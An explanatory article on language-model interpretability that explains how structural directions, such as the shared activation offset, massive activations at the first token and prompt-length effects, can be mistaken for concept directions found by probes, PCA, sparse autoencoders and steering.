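# Structural directions in language model activations and how they are mistaken for concepts

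## How concept directions are found and what a structural direction is

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. As it runs, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, examine these vectors to learn what information the model has at each stage. Much of their work involves looking for concept directions, which are directions in the space of these vectors that stand for something a person can name, such as sentiment, honesty or the tendency to refuse a request.

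Some prominent directions reflect how the model is built, where a token sits in the text, how common a word is, or how much probability the model gives to its answer, rather than a concept. A researcher searching for honesty may well find one of these directions and label it "honesty". The error can go unnoticed because the direction can still score well on a test set. How this happens depends on what the vectors contain and how the search works.

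### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vector for each token as a running sum:

h(layer ℓ) = h(0) + all the attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ

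Here h(0) is the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token and layer an activation. Blocks only add to the sum, so a vector that an early block adds stays there unless a later block adds its opposite.

The blocks do not take in the raw sum. Modern models normalize the stream before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, and this arrangement goes by the name of pre-layer normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step of it, for models of the Llama family, as

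h(next) = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), with RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where F is the block, d the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ the length of the vector. The original formula, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which Sun and colleagues absorb into the next weight matrix. Without the gain, every normalized vector lies on a sphere. With it, the vectors lie on an ellipsoid centred at the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves.

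A block receives only the direction of the activation h, not its length. Doubling h leaves the block's input unchanged but halves the relative weight of what the block adds. This fits the results of Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), who compared angle and length in seven language models and found that the angle carries most of the information about concepts.

RMSNorm also subtracts nothing. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, which has little to do with the average activation over many texts. That average, called the offset, is usually far from zero, and neither method is designed to remove it.

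### Concepts as directions

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction v, the coordinate v·h (the dot product of v with the activation h) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding v to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all of a model's features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify a single model, layer,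 feature and body of data.

One of their cases shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and then tried to recover the board from its activations. Linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing "black piece" from "white piece", but 99% at distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece". The activations encoded the board by whose piece was on each square, rather than by color as the researchers had first assumed.

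### Five tools

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts with the concept and texts without it, records an activation for each (often at the last token), and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Barez and colleagues use the example of a refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on prompts it refuses minus its average on matched prompts it answers.

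A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from the activation h, for instance by logistic regression: p(concept) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w and b that minimize prediction error, and w is used as the direction. This direction can differ from the difference of means, because a probe can put a large weight on a coordinate where the two class averages are close if the values vary so little within each class that the coordinate still separates the classes.

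Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component or PC1. Each later component is the direction of most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The direction of largest variation may have nothing to do with the concept. Barez and colleagues report that on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, PCA did worse than most of the other methods at both tasks.

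A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary D:

h ≈ D·z, with most entries of z equal to zero

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature or latent. They name it after training by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

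Steering and ablation test the effect of a direction from any of these sources. Steering adds the direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of h along v, so later blocks receive h − (v·h)v if v has length 1.

None of the first four procedures contains the concept itself. In the difference of means and the probe, the concept comes only from the researcher's choice of texts, so anything else that differs between the two sets of texts also affects the direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that because models pack many features into overlapping directions, a steering direction found from a limited set of contrasting examples may contain other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*,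 created this situation deliberately. One of their tasks was to find the direction for harmful requests in data where the style of the prompt (a plain request, or one framed as role-play or a hypothetical) largely predicted the label. A direction could then score well in training by encoding style alone. They exposed such directions by weakening, removing or reversing the link between style and harm in the test data.

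### Splitting an activation into parts

A formula from Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, makes the problem exact. Take many texts of equal length, fix a layer, and let h(c,t) be the activation for text c at token position t. Then

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

The first term, μ, is the offset, which is the mean over all texts and positions. The position effect pos(t) is the mean over texts at position t, minus μ. The context effect ctx(c) is the mean over the positions of text c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three terms. This decomposition, called a two-way analysis of variance, is useful for keeping track of the parts of an activation. It is an identity that holds for any table of vectors, even random numbers, so it is not a finding in itself. Its terms also depend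 on the sample of texts.

Consider a difference of means. The offset cancels, and three differences survive:

v = (difference in average pos) + (difference in average ctx) + (difference in average resid)

Suppose a researcher compares honest answers with deceptive ones, reading the activation at the last token, and the deceptive answers are ten tokens longer. The first bracket is then not zero. Even if the model had no representation of honesty, v would be a nonzero vector, and it could separate new honest answers from deceptive ones quite well as long as they had the same difference in length.

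PCA is open to the same trouble for a different reason. In a balanced table like this one the cross terms vanish, and the variance along any direction v is a plain sum:

variance of v·h = variance of v·pos + variance of v·ctx + variance of v·resid

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations have the largest total variance. If token position has a big effect on the activations, PC1 can be a position direction, with hardly any contribution from the content of the texts. Many models produce extreme values at the first token. These values are mostly part of pos(1), the position effect at the first token, and they can also make PC1 a position direction.

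Subtracting μ and pos(t) does not isolate the concept either. Song and Zhong found that the context vectors cluster by topic and document. The sentiment of a whole review would be in ctx(c), together with the review's subject, language and formatting. Word frequency varies from token to token, so it falls largely in the remainder, along with much of the word's meaning.

### What makes a direction structural

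A structural direction is one where architecture, position, word frequency, vector length or output statistics explain the coordinate v·h, and the concept that researchers credit it with does not. Output statistics include the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. The definition depends on what the coordinate varies with, not on its size or its share of the total variance. To apply it, one would change a factor such as position while holding the concept fixed, then change the concept while holding that factor fixed, and see which change moves the coordinate.

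Whether a direction counts as structural depends on what someone claims it represents. A direction whose coordinate rises steadily from the start of a text to its end is structural if someone has called it "narrative tension", but "position" would be a correct name for it. A direction can also be partly structural, since a vector from real data will often reflect both a concept and something else.

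Several of these directions hardly change, so they could be called "stationary", but the phrase "stationary direction" has no settled meaning in the literature and could mean at least three things.

"Structural" could mean constant across inputs, so that activations have nearly the same component along a direction v whatever the text. The offset shared by all activations gives each one such a component. The word could also mean constant across tokens, so that the component changes little from one token to the next within a text. An experiment in *the residual stream has a geometry of time*, a LessWrong post, suggests that information lasting over many tokens is concentrated in a small subspace. Such information could be meaningful, as the topic of a text is.

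A direction is structural in the third sense if it keeps the same orientation across layers. Many concept directions rotate. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers where the model assembles it. The average cosine was 0.285, where 1 would mean no rotation and 0 a right angle. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a cosine of 0.88–0.90 between neighbouring layers, but it found the same values for "pseudo-concepts", which are vectors made from randomly drawn texts. How fast a vector rotates from layer to layer may therefore be a property of the residual stream and not of the concept.

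"Stationary" has a different meaning in the study of time series, where a signal is stationary if its statistics, such as how strongly it correlates with its own past, stay the same over time. Such a signal can still jump at every step. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way and shows that language model activations are non-stationary, because their correlation with earlier tokens depends on the position in the text.

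### Readable, represented, used

Papers on concept directions often fail to distinguish three claims: that a label can be read from a direction, that the direction represents the concept, and that the model uses the direction.

The first claim is the weakest, and a probe that is accurate on fresh data is enough to establish it. But the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns might work by detecting how common a word is. Saying that the direction represents the concept means that the coordinate along it still tracks the concept when such correlated features no longer do. Karlekar and colleagues examine this with reversed test data.

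A model uses a representation when that representation affects what happens downstream. Lee and colleagues distinguish the "formation" of a representation from its "use" and note that probing cannot establish use. However, their "formation" requires only that a linear map can predict the feature, so it is closer to readability than to representation in the sense just given. A model can contain readable information without using it. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) with showing that probes can score highly on properties the model does not need for its task.

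Probe results can overstate or understate how much activations affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that cover the objects with ones from another image changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but the replacement no longer affected the answer. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into SAE features and ranked them by their weight in a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers, then by their influence on the model's own choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features that the probe relied on had little influence on the choice, although a smaller group mattered to both.

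Steering and ablation are the usual evidence that a model uses a direction, but the results can be misleading. An intervention can alter several features at once or change the output through a mechanism unrelated to the concept. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A successful intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but showing that it represents the concept it is named after requires separate evidence.

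A structural direction can be important to how the model works without representing the concept a researcher reads into it. Sun and colleagues describe vectors at a few tokens that are nearly the same whatever the text. These vectors in effect serve as extra model parameters, and attention heads can use them as a fixed reference point. Ablating such a direction may well damage the output. If a researcher had labelled the direction "honesty", the damage would be evidence that the model uses it, but not that the label is right.

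## The shared offset that makes unrelated activations look alike

The simplest structural direction is that of the offset μ, the mean activation over many varied texts. In many models, μ is larger than the differences between activations. All activations then lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, so texts with nothing in common appear similar. This tendency is called anisotropy.

"Similar" here refers to cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two activations a and b:

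cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### A worked example

Suppose the mean over a large body of text is μ = (10, 0, 0), and two texts have activations a = (10, 1, 0) and b = (10, 0, 1). Then

cos(a, b) = 100 / (√101 · √101) ≈ 0.99

Subtracting μ leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The offset produced all of the apparent similarity.

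More generally, write each activation as h = μ + x, where x is its deviation from the mean. If the deviations of unrelated texts have about the same length and no tendency to align, their average cosine is roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖x‖²)

If the offset is twice as long as the typical deviation, the cosine between unrelated activations is about 0.8, and if it is ten times as long, the cosine is about 0.99. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore little evidence that two activations are related unless random pairs have a much lower cosine.

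Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of programs for three models trained on computer code. Even at each model's least anisotropic layer, it was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. These numbers are probably higher than they would be for single tokens from varied texts, because each vector was an average over a whole program, which smooths out differences between tokens. Every program also solved a programming-contest problem, so part of the common direction may reflect that kind of code.

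The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) found strong anisotropy in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but much less in Llama-2. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) notes that the Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers but more anisotropic than state-space models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent models and found about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model.

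### Where the offset comes from

There is no agreed explanation for anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) connects it to attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which tokens the model draws information from. During training, these vectors drift along a shared direction, which allows the model to concentrate attention on fewer tokens. The paper also found anisotropy in transformers for other kinds of data, so it is not specific to language.

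*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the offset through the training of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The offset generally grew relative to the typical activation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Attention and feed-forward blocks both amplified it early in training, but later most of the amplification came from the feed-forward blocks.

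RMSNorm does not undo the growth because it does not subtract anything from the activations. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related case in which adding a constant to a model's weights shifts every output coordinate equally. RMSNorm does not remove this shift, which continues through the residual stream only partly diluted.

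An offset could be useful to the model. Blocks receive only the direction of an activation, so without an offset, a weak feature, 0.5f, and a strong one, 5f, would give them the same input. With an offset, μ + 0.5f and μ + 5f point in different directions, so a block could respond to the feature's strength. This may be why the offset exists, but that has not been demonstrated.

### When a few coordinates dominate

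The example above put the whole offset in one coordinate, and real models can come close to that. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes

aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They computed these contributions for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four older models whose activations have 768 coordinates. In the later layers, between one and five coordinates dominated the total. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. Its mean in the final layer was 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08.

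A large but constant coordinate pushes all cosines towards 1, while the other coordinates determine which pairs are more alike. Subtracting the mean removes its effect. If the coordinate also varies a lot, it determines the ranking itself, and subtracting the mean does not help. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate and recomputed the cosines. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one deletion, but 23% after three.

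Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After standardization, cosines agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions.

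### How the offset enters a concept vector

The offset enters a concept vector most directly when a raw activation is used as the vector. For example, a researcher who wants a "fantasy" direction might average the activations of many fantasy stories. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each story, leaving the offset μ plus whatever else the stories have in common.

Jorgensen and colleagues showed in 2023 that the shared offset can hide what distinguishes one set of activations from another. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sports) and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations for each genre. To interpret the three vectors, they listed the output tokens that had the largest dot product with each one, a method known as the logit lens. At layer 29, the top five were the same for every genre: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense"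 and "fateful". They then subtracted the mean activation over a sample of ordinary training text, a step they called mean-centring. After this, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious". At layer 40, the uncentred fantasy list did contain "enchanted", in sixth place behind the same five words, so the genre was already present in the vector but was small compared with the offset.

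Centring also improved steering. In GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to the model's activations while it handled a new case without examples. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it would help, so the offset is not the only reason a vector steers badly.

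Even after centring, the concept is mixed with other features. Subtracting the mean activation on general web text from the mean on the fantasy stories leaves a vector that represents "short story" and "written by GPT-3.5" as well as fantasy. A baseline of stories in other genres would remove more of these extra features.

PCA is another route if the researcher omits the usual first step of subtracting the mean. For a direction v of length 1, uncentred PCA maximizes

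mean of (v·h)² = variance of v·h + (v·μ)²

When the offset is long, the last term dominates and the top direction is close to μ. At the input to a late feed-forward block of Qwen3-0.6B, Cao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.99 between the mean and the top direction of uncentred activations. Almost every token had a positive coordinate along that direction. Someone who ran this analysis on honest statements alone would find a direction on which every statement scored positive, and might call it "honesty", even though dishonest statements would also score positive on it.

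The third route is to compare class means by cosine. Averaging makes the problem worse because it shrinks individual deviations but not the offset. Diera and colleagues tested whether any programming language sits at the centre of a code model's representations, as earlier work had suggested Go does. They subtracted the mean before comparing languages. Centring does not correct for differences in program length, and solutions averaged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust, so they also kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. With both controls, the languages formed groups but had no universal centre.

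Subtracting the overall mean from the means of two equal-sized classes always leaves two exactly opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1. A negative cosine between centred class means is therefore not evidence that the model represents the two concepts as opposites.

### When the offset cancels

A difference of means avoids most of this, but the offset cancels only if it is equal in both classes. Suppose that each activation is s·μ + x, where the average of s is s₁ in the class with the concept and s₀ in the other. Then

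v = (s₁ − s₀)μ + mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

and the first term vanishes only when s₁ = s₀. Take μ = (10, 0, 0) again, a true concept difference of (0, 1, 0), and an offset 20% larger in the first class. Then v = (2, 1, 0). Its cosine is 0.89 with the offset and only 0.45 with the concept. Because the offset is so long, a modest difference in its size is enough to dominate v.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, had to deal with such differences. They studied three models that produce text and images with the same weights, and asked whether a steering vector found in one medium works in the other. In Emu3.5, activations for text tokens were about 19 times as long as those for image tokens, and in Liquid about three times. They therefore rescaled every activation to length 1 before centring,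 and then subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The average cosines between random activations in the middle layers changed as follows:

| Model | Two text tokens | Two image tokens | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 → 0.17 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.65 → −0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.45 → 0.18 | 0.17 → −0.16 |
| Liquid | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.42 → −0.08 |

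Text and images each have their own offset, and subtracting the midpoint places the two on opposite sides of the origin. This is why some similarity remains within each medium and the values between them are negative. Subtracting each medium's own mean would bring all three columns close to zero.

These separate offsets hid a real correspondence between images and text. In UniAR, the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. But the happy-minus-sad vectors from images and from text had a cosine of 0.47, and Zeng and colleagues put the chance level at about ±0.03. Each vector is a difference within one medium, so that medium's offset cancels. The offsets would not cancel in a vector for "image as opposed to text", and in Emu3.5 the text activations would largely determine that vector because they have much larger norms.

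### What 500 concept vectors have in common

Single words often have no natural opposite to subtract. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a method that other researchers have adopted, which records the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracts the mean activation for 100 unrelated baseline words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that reads the activation at the word itself, because in early layers information about the word has not yet moved to later tokens. It subtracts the baseline because the component shared by all words would otherwise dominate the cosine similarities.

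*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied Lindsey's method to 500 words in the model Gemma3-27B. The resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.032, so little of the common offset remained. But the standard deviation of the cosines was 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in 5,376 dimensions, and many pairs of vectors were strongly alike or strongly opposed. Random vectors would vary that much only if they were confined to about a dozen dimensions.

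The researchers added each vector to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". It detected some concepts, such as garlic, every time and others, such as irony, never. PC1, the largest shared dimension, held 18.4% of the variance of the 500 vectors after they were scaled to equal length. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the mean vector of the 242 concepts that the model detected more often and that of the other 258 (cosine 0.97).

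PC1 is unlikely to be a remnant of the offset. Changing the baseline shifts all 500 vectors equally, and PCA subtracts any common shift, so the baseline can affect PC1 only through the scaling to equal length. The concept vectors contain PC1 in different amounts, some positive and some negative.

The detected-minus-undetected direction appears to contrast plain fact with uncertainty. The logit lens linked one end of it to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science and concrete objects scored high on it, while self-correction and abstract concepts scored low. Steering along it made the model's answers more assertive and less cautious. It was almost at right angles to the refusal direction. The recipe reads the activation at the last token before the model's reply, so each vector, including the one for "garlic", may well reflect how the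 model is about to answer as well as the topic.

To test how much of the detection came from this shared part, the researchers took concepts that the model usually detected and replaced only their coordinate along the direction with that of an undetected concept. The detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping the coordinate and replacing everything else lowered the rate to 44.4%, so the shared component mattered about as much as the rest of the vector. The cosine of 0.97 makes the shared component look more dominant than that, partly because a difference of means leans towards axes with high variance. The coordinate alone explained 31% of the variance in how often the model detected each concept, while the full vectors explained 44%.

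## Massive activations and the nearly constant vectors they create

The offset describes the average token, but every text also contains a few tokens whose activations are far from average. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.2. At the first token, one coordinate is near 2,600 and another near −1,500, almost regardless of the text.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number rather than a token's whole vector. The paper counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. For a short sentence, a layer of Llama 2 7B holds about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. They always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. In Llama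 2 13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with large values at most tokens, whereas a massive activation belongs to a few tokens only. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them was a coordinate with massive activations. The two can coincide in other models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions but no massive activations. (Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a further connection, to word frequency.)

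Centring removes an outlier dimension whose value is nearly constant, but not a massive activation. If a dimension is 1,000 at one token and 0 at the other 49, its mean is 20. Subtracting that mean leaves 980 at the first token and −20 at the rest.

### From early blocks to late ones

In 2026, a different group (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) traced massive activations through the model block by block. They number the attention and feed-forward blocks in a single sequence, so attention blocks are odd and feed-forward blocks are even.

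| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has an ordinary size until block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds extreme values to a few coordinates. The residual connection carries these values forward nearly unchanged, because later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the model, block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

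The cancellation can be nearly exact. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports that an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds −300.5 to coordinate 788 at the first token, and the last layer adds 299.75 back. A concept vector from a middle layer can therefore contain a large component that is absent from the model's final activations.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

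The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input:

F(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

Here x is the normalized activation, the W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) is close to z when z is large and positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the blocks that write and cancel massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes its input at the affected tokens. Replacing SiLU(z) with z gives, for output coordinate k,

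F_k(x) ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀ Sₖ x

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the rows of W_gate and W_up, Dₖᵢ is an entry of W_down, and Sₖ is the symmetric part of the matrix Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ. The output is quadratic in x because the block multiplies one linear function of x by another.

For the coordinates with massive activations, the matrix Sₖ is exceptionally large, and one of its eigenvalues, λ, is far larger than the others. If s is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, then

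F_k(x) ≈ λ (s·x)²

RMSNorm gives x the length √d, so s·x = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and x. The last step is therefore

F_k(x) ≈ λ d cos²θ

The paper prints this line as λ√d cos θ, which omits the square. With the square, the block is much more selective. Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096, so an input that points exactly along s produces 4,096λ, while an input whose cosine with s is 0.1 produces about 41λ. The square also means the output always has the sign of λ, which fits the observation that each coordinate always spikes in the same direction.

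The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together, and the ratio between them depends only on their eigenvalues. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this. The four largest values they found in Llama 2 7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to the first token and the last two to the period or newline, the ratio is about 1.7 at both tokens, although the values at the period or newline are only about a third as large.

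Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that normalization also contributes to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear in layer 7, where RMSNorm's learned gain enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others before the feed-forward block amplifies it. The derivation above includes this gain in the weight matrices.

### Why the first token

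The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector. In the early layers, this function turns almost any vector towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item of each model's vocabulary at the first position. In all seven models, more than 98% of items produced massive activations there, including 31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The items that produced massive activations at the first position rarely did so at later positions.

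Periods and newlines reach s in a similar way. In the early layers, many attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before it, so the model processes it almost as if it were the first token.

Which coordinates have massive activations depends largely on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. A list of spike coordinates from one model therefore can't be used to identify them in another, even one with the same architecture and training data.

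### From extreme values to a constant vector

Normalization turns an activation with a few extreme values into a vector that is almost the same every time. Take d = 4,096 and suppose that the first token has the values 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and values of size 0.5 in all the others. Its length is about 3,002. RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by √4,096 = 64, which gives

- 2,600 → 55.4
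- −1,500 → −32.0
- 0.5 → 0.01

At an ordinary token where every value has size 0.5, normalization would scale each value to size 1. The two extreme values therefore make the other values about 94 times smaller after normalization than they would be at an ordinary token. If the first tokens of two texts share these extreme values but have unrelated values elsewhere, the cosine similarity between their vectors is above 0.999.

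In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens vary before block 4 but have cosines close to 1 with each other after it. Shi and colleagues found the same stability across inputs and layers in Qwen3-4B. That model adds no special token at the start of a text, so its first token is an ordinary word that changes from text to text, and a fixed start token cannot explain the stability.

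Such vectors can serve as extra model parameters. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left both measures almost unchanged, which shows that the model depends on these values but not on how they vary between texts.

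The exact size of massive activations may matter less than the direction they produce. Raman and colleagues removed the extreme value inside a feed-forward block of Llama 3.2 3B, just before the last weight matrix. The two largest values in the block's output fell from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22, but the ratio between them stayed the same. Perplexity rose only from 5.6 to 6.2. When they removed the extreme values from the output itself, perplexity rose above one million. The first change probably did less damage because the smaller pair still pointed the normalized vector in roughly the usual direction.

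### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of what they mean. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. When none is, many heads put most of the weight on the first token.

The constant vector makes this easy to learn. A head computes each token's key from its normalized vector. Since the first token's vector is nearly constant and has only a few large coordinates, its key is nearly constant too, and it lies in a space of one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the first token gets the most attention in almost every text. In other heads, attention depends on the content of the text.

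*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that sink tokens contribute little to a head's output despite the attention they receive, because their value vectors are small. A head can therefore shrink its output by attending to a sink. If it gives 90% of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and divides the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as before, its output is about a tenth as large as it would have been without the sink.

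### How prompt length enters a concept vector

Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all tokens of each prompt, then takes the difference of means between prompts with a concept and prompts without it. The prompts with the concept have 10 tokens and the others have 50. In one coordinate, the first token of every prompt has a value of 1,000 and all other tokens have 0. The concept raises the average in a different coordinate by 5. These numbers are illustrative, but spikes of this size are common.

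| | 10-token prompts (with concept) | 50-token prompts (without) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike coordinate | 1,000/10 = 100 | 1,000/50 = 20 | 80 |
| Concept coordinate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The difference of means contains 80 units from prompt length and 5 from the concept, so its cosine with the true concept direction is 0.06. The vector mostly measures length, and using it as a classifier would label a 50-token prompt that has the concept as lacking the concept.

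In general, a spike of size M contributes M(1/n₁ − 1/n₀) when the two classes have prompts of n₁ and n₀ tokens. Even with prompts of 20 and 21 tokens, a spike of 1,000 adds 2.4 units, about half as much as the concept in the example. Raman and colleagues measured a spike of about 9,000 in Qwen2.5 7B, which would add about 21 units for the same prompts.

Giving both classes the same average length does not solve the problem, because the contribution depends on the average of 1/n. If every prompt in one class has 30 tokens, while half of the other class has 10 and half has 50, both classes average 30 tokens. The spike contributes an average of 33 units to the first class and 60 to the second. Punctuation can have a similar effect in models such as Llama 2 7B, where a text with a period has a second spike token that a text without a period may lack. Reading only the last token avoids the averaging,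 but that token may be a period or newline with a spike.

Steering with such a vector mostly changes the spike coordinate, so a change in the model's output would be poor evidence about the concept.

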